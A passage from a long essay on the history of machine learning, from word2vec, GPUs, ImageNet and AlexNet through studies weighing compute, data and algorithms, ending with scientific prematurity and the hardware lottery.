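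A follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), describes training on about 30 billion words, by its estimate 100 to 1,000 times as many as earlier work typically used. Word2vec could not replace a language model, though. On a test of choosing a sentence's missing word from five candidates, Skip-gram scored 48%, compared with 55.4% for recurrent networks. Combining them raised the score to 58.9%.

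### Graphics processors

Word2vec reduced the computation needed for training by leaving out most of the network. Other researchers kept the network and looked for faster hardware. Video games require the same calculation for many parts of the screen at once, so a graphics processor contains hundreds of simple cores that work in parallel. The multiplications in a neural network can be divided among these cores in the same way.

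In 2006 the chip maker Nvidia announced CUDA, a system for running non-graphics programs on its graphics processors. CUDA drew little interest at first, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years.

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) cited Banko and Brill's experiments and Google's translation models, and argued that simple models had beaten complex ones because people could train them on far more data. Faster training might therefore make complex models competitive. The three researchers worked on deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled examples. Recent networks of this kind had 1.6 to 3.8 million adjustable numbers, and the researchers wanted to train networks with 100 million.

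Researchers measured how long a graphics card and an ordinary dual-core processor each took to train a single layer on a million examples.

| Connections in the layer (millions) | Two-core processor | Graphics card | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 times |
| 4.2 | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 times |
| 37 | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 times |
| 45 | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 times |

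Much of the difference at the larger sizes comes from the ordinary processor slowing down. The third layer has about nine times as many connections as the second but took the processor 31 times as long. The card was about 10 times faster than the processor for networks in which each unit connects to only a small patch of the image. With these sparser connections, Raina and colleagues could train a four-layer network with nearly 100 million adjustable numbers in about a day instead of several weeks.

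A graphics card could also read its own memory several times faster than an ordinary processor could read DRAM, which helped with the problem Bengio and colleagues met in 2003. But moving data onto the card was slow. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two tables of a million numbers each, the arithmetic took 0.5% of the time and moving the numbers took the rest. They therefore kept the whole network on the card, where it had to fit in one gigabyte.

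Other groups had used graphics processors for image networks in 2006 and for support vector machines, which are not neural networks, in 2008. Geoffrey Hinton's group used CUDA in 2009 to train a network that recognised speech. According to Understanding AI, Hinton then told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards and asked the company for a free one, but it refused.

### ImageNet

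Image recognition needed labeled pictures, which were scarce for most of the 2000s. Standard collections had tens of thousands. Fei-Fei Li built a smaller one, Caltech 101, with about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories. She checked the images herself over several months, and found that programs did better with larger and more varied collections.

When Li moved to Princeton in 2007, she decided to collect pictures of every kind of object that people commonly recognise. She took about 22,000 categories from WordNet and searched the web for pictures of each. People then had to confirm what the pictures showed. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to do this. Amazon's online marketplace, Mechanical Turk, let them hire as many people as they could pay, and the work took two years. Three people looked at each of about 14 million pictures.

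Storing the collection was not a serious obstacle, but the web search and the marketplace were harder to replace. Grosse's *CSC321 Lecture 12* gives the collection's size as 50 gigabytes, compared with 60 megabytes for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Even in 2000, disk space for 50 gigabytes would have cost only about $2,500.

Many colleagues doubted that the algorithms of the time could use so many pictures. One mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far". The main computer vision conference accepted her paper in 2009, but only for a poster session.

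Li then started an annual contest on a subset with 1,000 categories. Its main measure was top-5 error, the share of pictures whose correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011. According to Understanding AI, the first winner was only slightly better than existing work, and the second barely improved on the first. Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right. Judging by those two years, a large labelled collection did not bring much progress by itself.

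### AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won the contest with a neural network that became known as AlexNet. They describe it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

AlexNet is a convolutional network. Each of its first five layers contains small filters that detect the same pattern at every position in the picture. A filter in the first layer covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it needs 363 weights, and the network reuses them across the whole picture. The last three layers, in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before, classify the picture into one of the 1,000 categories. The network has 60 million adjustable numbers, most of them in those three layers.

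The Toronto team trained its network on 1.2 million labelled pictures, going through them about 90 times. This took five to six days on two Nvidia graphics cards with three gigabytes of memory each, at a rate of more than 200 pictures per second. The network was too big for one card, so each card held half of the units, and the two exchanged results only at certain layers.

The winning error rate of 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. A single network reached 18.2%, and averaging five reduced this to 16.4%. The other two had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million pictures. One network trained this way, with an extra layer, reached 16.6% on its own, so more labelled pictures probably still helped. The runner-up also averaged several programs, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

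### What was new in AlexNet

Most of AlexNet's design was old. Yann LeCun had developed convolutional networks for reading handwriting more than 20 years earlier, and by the mid-1990s banks were using them to process cheques. AlexNet had eight layers, only one more than a network LeCun described in 1998, but it had a thousand times as many adjustable numbers as the earlier network's 60,000.

The table lists the main parts of AlexNet with the earlier work that its paper cites and the effects it reports.

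| Part | Earlier work | Reported effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional layers | From 1980 | Removing a middle layer costs about 2 points of accuracy on the first guess |
| Training on shifted and mirrored copies of pictures | By 2003 | Without them, the network memorises too much |
| Units that output x if it is positive and otherwise 0 | 2010 | On a small test, training is six times faster |
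| Dropout, which switches off half the units in two layers at random during training | 2012, by the same group | Much less memorising, but about twice as many training steps |
| Adjusting each unit's output to that of its neighbours | A similar method in 2009 | 1.2 points lower top-5 error |
| Summarising neighbouring units in overlapping groups | Usually without overlap | 0.3 points lower |
| Splitting a larger network between two cards | A similar layout in 2011 | 1.2 points lower than a smaller network on one card |

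The last three rows add up to less than 3 points, while a single AlexNet beat the runner-up by 8. The other methods mattered mainly because they made it possible to train such a large network. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with networks of this size using the older kind of unit. Without dropout and altered pictures, the network would have fitted its training examples too closely to recognize objects well in new pictures.

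The AlexNet team's explanations shifted a little. In 2012 they wrote that the memory on the cards and the training time they would tolerate limited the network's size, and that faster processors and larger datasets should improve the results. When a journal reprinted the paper in 2017, they called ImageNet the essential missing ingredient. Yet ImageNet had existed for three years by the time they won, and programs of other kinds had gained little from it. Programmers had also been running convolutional networks on graphics cards since 2006, mostly for smaller tasks. AlexNet combined a large labelled collection, fast cards and a suitable network, so its success can't show how much each contributed, or whether a large network could have worked some years earlier.

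### The change of opinion

In the late 2000s, most researchers did not expect this result. The Understanding AI article describes a Princeton course its writer took in the fall of 2008, which left the impression that neural networks were a backwater. The course met in the same building where Li's team was assembling ImageNet. Around the time of AlexNet, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues. According to the Toronto team, the reason was that the paper used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

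Opinion changed within a year or two. When Krizhevsky presented the results in Florence in October 2012, LeCun called them a turning point in the history of computer vision. Google bought the Toronto team's company for $44 million within months. By 2015, larger networks and better hardware had reduced the contest error by another factor of three.

Support vector machines lost their lead in vision partly because people had used them with features that experts had designed. AlexNet's rivals in 2012 learned only how to combine such features into a decision, so more pictures could improve the decision but not the features. AlexNet learned both from the pictures. Each additional picture also increased the computation for kernel methods by more than the last, whereas the computation needed to train a network on one more picture does not depend on how many there already are.

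Work on learning from unlabelled pictures also declined. Deep belief networks had been attractive partly because labels were scarce and the networks could be trained first on unlabelled data. AlexNet skipped that stage, though its creators still expected unlabelled pictures to help, especially if computing power grew faster than the supply of labels.

Language research shifted to neural networks more slowly. By 2012, an n-gram model could use trillions of words, far more than any neural language model could. Word vectors spread sooner than complete neural models because researchers could add them to their existing parsers and name finders.

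## Later tests of which input had been missing, 2015 to 2026

AlexNet's success was consistent with almost any explanation of the slow start. Since then, researchers have tried to separate the effects of the different inputs. Some compared when each input became available, and others fitted statistical models to data on hundreds of programs. A few calculated how much old computers would have cost to use, or what those computers could have trained.

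### The dates of six advances

In an article for Edge, Wissner-Gross based his case for data on six advances, and gave the age of the method and of the dataset behind each.

| Advance | Method | Age of method (years) | Dataset | Age of dataset (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov models | 10 | Spoken Wall Street Journal articles and other texts | 3 |
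| Deep Blue's chess victory, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
| Watson, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources | 1 |
| GoogLeNet's object recognition, 2014 | Convolutional networks | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
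| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |
| Mean | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

The averages are correct, but he dated the two inputs differently. He dated each method from its first publication, even where the program used a much later variant, but dated Watson's documents from their last update. Counting from Wikipedia's opening in 2001 would make Watson's dataset 10 years old and raise the mean dataset age to 4.2 years. Dating the methods by their latest versions would shrink the methods' ages to almost nothing, since GoogLeNet's design was new in 2014 and IBM's team had built Watson's software in the four years before it competed.

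Datasets could also be new at the time of an advance by coincidence. Suppose researchers in a field replace their standard dataset every five years, and data has no effect on when advances happen. An advance would then come 2.5 years after the latest dataset on average, which is close to what Wissner-Gross found.

He chose six successes and no failures, so the table can't show how often a new dataset led to nothing. It also has no column for hardware. IBM built new chess chips for the 1997 match and ran Watson on servers it had introduced in 2010, so the hardware was sometimes as new as the data. The Atari "dataset" is software that runs old video games, most of them from the 1970s and 1980s. It produces new examples as long as a program keeps playing, which makes computing time at least as important as the collection of games.

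The history of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories, helps show how data and hardware depended on each other. Graduate students did most of the labelling at a summer school in 2008, under Hinton and two of his students. Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2024), in *How Small is Big Enough?*, interviewed people involved, surveyed users and analysed citations to 28,393 papers. They found that CIFAR-10 became a standard partly because it was small enough for a personal computer. Researchers could test a network design on it before trying ImageNet. A larger collection might have been less useful at the time. The citations show that researchers relied on CIFAR-10, but not how much longer the same progress would have taken without it.

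### Dividing the credit

Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) estimated training compute, the number of floating-point operations used to train a program, for over 120 notable programs. Training compute doubled about every 20 months until around 2010, roughly the pace at which chips improved, and about every six months afterwards. Over ten years, the earlier rate multiplies compute by 64 and the later rate by about a million. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

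These trends don't show how much of the improvement in results was due to compute. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried to work this out from the published accuracy of ImageNet programs. They fitted the formula

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C increases with the logarithm of training compute and D with the logarithm of the number of training pictures. Both can also increase with the year of publication. If a later program does better with the same compute and pictures, the difference counts as an improvement in algorithms under the formula.

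Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit. In an invented example, a program gets 50% of answers right, 60% with a new algorithm, 65% with a faster computer and 90% with both. Adding the algorithm first credits it with 10 points and the computer with 30. Adding the computer first credits it with 15 points and the algorithm with 25. Averaging the two orders gives the algorithm 17.5 points and the computer 22.5. Of the 40 points gained, 15 appear only when the program has both improvements, and the method splits those equally. A group that could make only one improvement would have gained just 10 or 15 points, so an input's share of the credit does not show whether it was the binding constraint.

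The comparisons below begin with AlexNet or ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015. ViT-e is a very large image network based on the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models of the 2020s.

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | – |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |

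Data's share is small in these comparisons, but they begin with AlexNet, which was already trained on ImageNet, the dataset Wissner-Gross considered decisive. They measure only the effect of adding more images, so the small share does not necessarily contradict him.

MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, describes a similar analysis of over 200 language models published since 2012. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, but growth in compute still contributed more to progress than algorithms did. By this estimate, the Transformer was equivalent to almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

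In February 2026, Anson Ho, who co-led the language study, collected later estimates for Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Their central figures ranged from a 3-fold to a 20-fold reduction in required compute each year, with error ranges stretching from 1.1 to about 300. Ho's best guess was 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 50. His earlier study had assumed that every laboratory had equally good algorithms at any given date. Parker Whitfill, a critic, calculated that correcting this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

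Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. According to MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), they separated compute from progress shared across the field and from each company's own advantages. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. This is strong evidence about competition between recent models but little evidence about the 2000s, because web text and two decades of research were available for building all 809 models. An input available for every model can't explain the differences between them, even if it is essential.

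### Algorithms that need scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute for small and large networks. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without recent improvements. Most improvements, tested individually, cut the required compute by less than half. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together suggested that a modern Transformer needed 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network introduced in 1997, but the measured difference was 7.9 times.

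This was far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's earlier study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation when they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. As compute C increased, the Transformer's prediction error fell faster. Suppose that, above some unavoidable minimum, the error is a × C^(−α) for the LSTM and b × C^(−β) for the Transformer. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, the Transformer then needs less compute by a factor of

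(a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

If β is greater than α, the advantage grows with C. For example, when α/β = 0.8, it roughly quadruples with every thousandfold increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and 352-fold at those of 2023. A better balance between network size and the amount of text, published in 2022, contributed another factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied by the 2023 figure, these give a total gain of about 3,400-fold, most of it from the Transformer and the better balance.

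The calculation relies on a long extrapolation, from LSTMs trained with less than 10^17 FLOPs to about 10^22. The researchers also point out that specialists spent years learning to train large Transformers but gave large LSTMs little such attention, so LSTMs might improve with better settings. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for scale effects in published models but did not have enough data to test them.

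The small experiments are more relevant to the 2000s than the extrapolation. The three-week training run on news text by Bengio and colleagues in 2003 used about 2 × 10^15 multiplications, or 4 × 10^15 FLOPs if each multiplication came with an addition. Gundlach and colleagues measured the 7.9-fold gain at roughly that scale. If the gain applied to Bengio's network, which was simpler than an LSTM, all the tested improvements together would have shortened the run to less than three days. Even with those improvements, five passes through a billion words would have taken about six months on the same 40 processors.

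So a researcher given the Transformer in 2003 would probably have found it useful, but would have had little reason to expect a revolution. Gundlach and colleagues add that an algorithm could even do worse than its rivals in small experiments and better in large ones. In that case, a shortage of compute also prevents people from recognising a good idea.

### Better data or better algorithms

Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that studies of this kind miss the main cause of recent gains. In Beren's account, developers replaced raw web pages with carefully selected and artificially generated text, much of it close to the tasks they wanted models to perform. If a study counts only FLOPs and dates, the benefit of better text looks like algorithmic progress.

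In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Han describe a more direct test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public corpus. They trained models with these recipes on the different corpora, using up to 10^19 FLOPs each, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. The compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 12.0 when they moved from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one, and by a factor of 3.7 when they moved from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one.

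Multiplied together, these factors would give a 44-fold gain. But when Patel and Han changed both the recipe and the corpus, they measured a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, so the two improvements overlap a good deal when measured by compute. At one fixed budget, however, the sum of a separate effect for each recipe and each corpus accounted for 88% of the variation in test scores, and the researchers concluded that the gains were mostly independent.

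The gains from better data in this experiment came largely from choosing better web pages, whereas most researchers in 2000 had no large collection to choose from. Most of the corpora are selections from the same web crawls. The 2019 corpus had only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the makers of the 2025 corpus used a trained classifier to pick text that would help a model. The talkie project's experience with scanned books suggests that cleaning text would also have helped in 2000.

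The result also depends on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a corpus that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, scored lower than those trained on the 2019 corpus. Patel and Han think this is because the tests consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They also expect careful selection of text to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text.

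Patel and Han's results conflict with those of Gundlach and colleagues less than they appear to. Gundlach's group measured prediction error on one kind of text, so it could not count gains from a better corpus. Patel and Han started from the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that was already a Transformer, so they could not count the gain from replacing LSTMs. Each experiment therefore left out the largest gain found in the other. The two estimates of the combined gain from the many smaller design changes are roughly similar, at a factor of 2.6 in one experiment and 3.7 in the other.

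### Seventy years of hardware prices

MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026) argues that hardware was the binding constraint, specifically how much computation a dollar could buy. The group points out that many of the ideas were old. Claude Shannon described predicting the next letter or word from earlier ones in 1948, Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron in 1957, and several people discovered forms of backpropagation before it came into general use in the 1980s.

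The article then estimates the price of 10^26 FLOPs, about what a leading model of 2026 needs, at three dates.

| Year | Hardware | Cost in 2026 dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1946 | ENIAC, an early electronic computer | 9 billion trillion |
| 2012 | Titan, then the fastest supercomputer | 12 billion |
| 2026 | Rented Nvidia H100 processors | 105 million |

ENIAC did about 500 operations a second, or 1.4 × 10^11 FLOPs over nine years of continuous running. The job would therefore have needed some 700 trillion ENIACs, each costing about $12 million in 2026 dollars, including electricity.

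On these figures, the price fell by a factor of about 720 billion between 1946 and 2012. The article gives 719 trillion, a thousand times too much, and therefore concludes that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times as much as investment over the period. With the correct figure, the ratio is less than two.

Another problem with the investment figure is that it treats growth in compute as growth in spending. The article assumes growth of 1.5 times a year up to 2012, which is the rate Epoch AI found for training compute and already includes the effect of falling prices. At that rate, compute grew about 420 billion-fold from 1946 to 2012 while its price fell 720 billion-fold, so spending on a typical notable program did not grow at all. After 2012, by the same method, compute grew about 740 million-fold and its price fell only 114-fold, so spending must have risen more than 6 million-fold.

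Read this way, the figures support part of the argument, because until 2012 researchers got more computation almost entirely through falling prices. But the figures also show that hardly anyone had tried spending much more, so the price of hardware was a firm limit only for a given budget. The calculation proves that nobody could have trained a 2026 model in 1946, but it does not rule out training a much smaller, still useful model in 2005.

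MIT FutureTech also argues that better algorithms and data depended on hardware, because researchers with faster machines would have seen sooner which ideas worked, and good results would have attracted people and money. Developing the Transformer did take a lot of computation by the standards of the 2000s. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the experiments in the Transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOPs. Bengio's 40 processors would have needed over 500 years to do that much computation.

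Other improvements needed much less compute. Barnett examined 36 improvements used in two leading open models and found that about half would have been possible even if no project could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2. Nine required hardly any training. The compute estimates are too low because they leave out failed experiments, but inventors with less compute might have found less demanding ways to test their ideas.

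The argument about data is strongest for web text, which exists because hundreds of millions of people bought computers. It is weaker for the scientific articles that publishers did not let programs read, and for ImageNet's labels, which took human labour. The cost estimates also leave out the data, as the article acknowledges.

### GPT-2 in 2005

The blogger Dynomight asked a narrower question in *Why Didn't We Get GPT-2 in 2005?* (2023). GPT-2 was the first language model to become widely known for writing passable prose. The fastest computer of 2005, BlueGene/L, belonged to a US nuclear weapons laboratory and could do 2.8 × 10^14 FLOPs per second. Dynomight put GPT-2's training at 10^21 FLOPs, which gives

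10^21 / (2.8 × 10^14) = 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days.

Estimates of the training compute in Dynomight's sources range from 1.9 × 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOPs, so training on BlueGene/L could have taken from 8 to 103 days. The assumed speed is also optimistic, because BlueGene/L reached it on a benchmark that keeps processors unusually busy. At a quarter of that speed, the central estimate becomes 165 days. MIT FutureTech assumed 25% utilization for Titan, but the only support it gives is that the figure was described as reasonable in the output of two AI models.

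The machine cost $290 million. If it lasted five years, 165 days of use would have cost about $26 million, not counting electricity, and a large company could have paid that.

BlueGene/L had enough memory to train GPT-2, though using it would have been awkward. The machine had 65,536 nodes, each a small computer with 512 megabytes of memory. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers of the network. Adam, the usual training method for such models, requires four stored numbers per parameter: the parameter itself, its latest correction and two running averages. At 4 bytes per number, that takes 24 gigabytes, about 48 times what one node held. Programmers could have spread each copy of the network over 128 nodes, with 64 gigabytes in total, and run 512 copies on different text. They would have had to write the software themselves, and moving numbers between nodes would have slowed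 the training.

One of Dynomight's readers doubted that there was enough text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages, which it found through links that Reddit users had upvoted. Reddit opened in June 2005, so nobody could have selected pages this way before then. But Google soon trained its n-gram models on 2 trillion tokens, more than 200 times the 9 billion in the public imitation of GPT-2's corpus, and it had its own ways of ranking pages. The text was therefore available to a search company, though the weapons laboratory would have had to collect it.

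Missing methods were a bigger obstacle. The Transformer, Adam and layer normalisation, a technique that keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range, did not exist in 2005. LSTMs did, but if Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 77 holds for a model of this kind, matching GPT-2 with an LSTM would have taken about 35 years instead of 165 days. BlueGene/L could therefore have trained GPT-2 only if its users had already known how to build the model.

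The same computer could have helped people find out, since even at a quarter of its speed it would have completed all the experiments in the Transformer paper in less than a week. Researchers would still have had to think of the design and get time on a nuclear weapons computer for a project with no obvious military use.

### An uncertain payoff

Dynomight doesn't think the missing methods are a full explanation, because they don't explain why nobody was looking for them. In another thought experiment, civilisation collapses and people later rebuild the technology of 2005. They know nothing about language models except that 10^21 FLOPs and a great deal of text are enough to make a useful one. Dynomight expects they would build one sooner than people actually did.

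By this account, the missing input was knowledge of what the work would yield. When the United States decided in 1961 to land people on the moon, engineers understood the physics and could plan how to do it. People working on language models in 2000 did not know how to make them much better, what it would cost or how good the result would be, so they took small steps. Cheaper computing made more experiments possible, and promising results attracted people and money, which led to more ideas.

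Google's translation work fits this explanation. The company kept adding text and processors while each doubling brought a measurable gain. Neural network results in 2003 gave no similar reason to scale up, because the network's advantage over n-grams was smaller on the larger of two corpora. But the thought experiment can't be run, and it assumes the survivors know that 10^21 FLOPs would be enough. To know that, somebody must have trained a model with about that much compute or measured how smaller models improve.

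Dynomight and MIT FutureTech both say that cheap computing produces evidence that attracts further effort. But Dynomight thinks the machines of 2005 were already good enough for people who knew what to aim for, while MIT FutureTech holds that people learned what to aim for only because machines improved. Prices and dates can't show which is right, because under both accounts interest grows as computing gets cheaper.

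### GPT-4 on the graphics cards of 2012

In *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) simulated how much training a laboratory with an unlimited budget could have done on the graphics cards that trained AlexNet. Their software estimates how much time a group of processors loses by exchanging data. As more cards share a job, each does less arithmetic between exchanges, and eventually they spend most of their time waiting for each other.

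With GTX 580 cards, the limit was surprisingly high. A three-month run could have reached 10^26 FLOPs with the cards still working at over 80% of their best sustained speed. Erdil and Besiroglu compare this to the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The run would have needed 16 million cards, which at $300 each would have cost about $5 billion, compared with some $400 million for the newer processors that trained GPT-4. MIT FutureTech's estimate of $12 billion for the same amount of computation on Titan is of a similar size, although the two calculations count different costs.

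The simulation assumes ideal conditions, and some of the card's specifications are guesses. The $5 billion also excludes electricity, the network and the computers that hold the cards. Each card could draw 244 watts, so together they would have needed almost 4 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. At the six cents per kilowatt-hour that MIT FutureTech used for Titan, three months of power would have added about $500 million.

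Text would have been a harder limit than it was for GPT-2. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, and a rule of thumb from 2022 recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. For 10^26 FLOPs, this gives

6 × N × 20N = 10^26,

so N is about 900 billion and D about 18 trillion. Buck and colleagues' English corpus from the crawls of 2012 and 2013 had 975 billion tokens, about a nineteenth of that. For 10^21 FLOPs, the same rule asks for only 58 billion tokens, which Google had many times over in 2007. A laboratory with unlimited money for hardware would therefore have run short of text somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

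### Modern methods on old machines

Researchers can sometimes test old inputs directly, most simply by running new software on an old computer and old software on a new one. Koch and colleagues did this for programs that solve optimisation problems, in a study cited in Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 paper. Over about 20 years, computers had become roughly 20 times faster, while better algorithms brought a factor of about 9 for one class of problem and 50 for a harder class. Hardware therefore contributed more than algorithms for the first class, but less for the second.

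The same paper describes the closest equivalent for neural networks. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network that LeCun and colleagues had used to read handwritten digits in 1989. He cut its error rate by more than half by adding later techniques, including dropout and a newer training method, without using more data or compute. Better ideas would therefore have helped considerably in 1989 with the data and machines of the time. But when Karpathy tried a miniature Transformer with the same amount of compute, it did badly. The original network already read digits well, so the test shows how much a working system could have improved, but it is weaker evidence about tasks on which neural networks had failed completely.

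In 2026 a hobbyist, dbrll, went further back with *ATTN/11*, a tiny Transformer for the PDP-11, a popular computer of the 1970s. It has 1,216 parameters and learns to reverse a row of eight digits, so that 4 7 4 9 6 3 6 5 becomes 5 6 3 6 9 4 7 4. An early version would have needed about 6.5 hours of training. To shorten this, dbrll set a separate learning rate for each part of the network, replaced slow calculations with lookup tables and used whole-number arithmetic. The final version learned the task in five and a half minutes on a real PDP-11/34A and ran in 32 kilobytes of memory. The Adam optimizer would have tripled the memory needed for the parameters, so dbrll used plain stochastic gradient descent.

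The experiment shows that a 1970s computer could train and run a Transformer, but not that anyone in the 1970s would have wanted one. The model reverses a list of digits, which, as Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* points out, an ordinary program can do easily. The programmer also knew that the design worked, and had tested it on a modern computer with some help from AI before moving it to the old machine. Someone inventing it in 1975 would have had to use computer time on every failed attempt.

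## How to judge whether an idea was premature

An idea can come too early because people lack the machines and data to make it work, or because they lack the knowledge to see what it is good for. Historians of science have mostly studied the second case, and they define "premature" differently from how engineers do.

### Premature discoveries in science

Stent (1972), in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. His main example was Oswald Avery's 1944 finding that genes consist of DNA. Geneticists knew about the finding but could not do much with it. In 1950, twenty geneticists wrote essays for the field's fiftieth anniversary. Only one gave Avery's work more than a passing mention, and he doubted that the DNA was pure.

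Chemists had thought that DNA repeated the same four units in a regular order, which would have made it too repetitive to carry information. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units differ between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase reported that when a virus infects a bacterium, most of its DNA enters the cell and most of its protein stays outside. By then geneticists could make sense of such a result, and within months they were speculating about a genetic code.

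An idea can be premature in this sense even if it is false. In the 1960s some psychologists reported that untrained animals acquired a memory after receiving extracts from trained ones. Others had trouble repeating the experiments. Stent called the theory premature "whether true or false", because nothing known about the brain explained how memories could be transferred this way.

*Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* (Hook, 2002) collects papers on Stent's idea. They start from the question of why scientists reject some discoveries that later prove valid. That question leaves out rejected claims that were wrong, so answering it can't show how often rejection is a mistake. In a later article, *Scientific Dissent*, Hook defended scientists who ignore premature claims. He cites the chemist Michael Polanyi, whose theory of how gases stick to solids was ridiculed in the 1910s and revived only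 in the 1950s. Polanyi thought his colleagues had been right to dismiss it, since a field that took every unorthodox claim seriously would be overwhelmed by bad ones.

The neural language model of 2003 was not premature by Stent's definition, because it used familiar mathematics and readers could see why similar vectors for similar words would help. It could have been premature only in the practical sense that the means to make it work were missing. People can apply that sense only in hindsight, because it also requires that the idea later worked, while Stent meant his definition to apply to current claims too.

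### Papers that woke up late

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured delayed recognition in 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year, and calculated how far the actual citations fell below the line:

B = Σ (line(t) − citations(t)) / max(1, citations(t)),

where the sum runs from the year of publication to the best year. A paper with no citations for ten years and 20 in the next would have a line that rises by two a year, so B is 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. A paper whose citations rise steadily has a B of zero.

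Ke and colleagues scored papers for delayed recognition and found no gap in the scores that would separate "sleeping beauties" from ordinary papers. A score of 90 would put a paper in the top 1%. For about 80% of the 1,000 most extreme cases, at least three quarters of the citations came from other fields, so recognition often came when researchers in another field found a use for the work.

Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, not whether its idea was feasible. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way of summarising many measurements with a few, has one of the highest scores for delayed recognition. Its citations rose sharply around 2002, but statisticians had already been using the method for decades.

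### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep neural networks, which took roughly three decades to win acceptance. She blames the delay largely on ordinary processors, which have slow access to memory. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics cards.

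The programming languages that AI students learned until the mid-1990s, Lisp and Prolog, were also well suited to logical rules and awkward for neural networks. Most researchers could hardly develop new hardware, since by Hooker's figures a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop.

The trouble with this argument is that supporters of any failed idea can blame the hardware. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware. She suggests that capsule networks may be a current example of an idea held back this way. These image networks group their units into "capsules", each meant to represent an object or part of one, and they run poorly on chips designed for ordinary neural networks.

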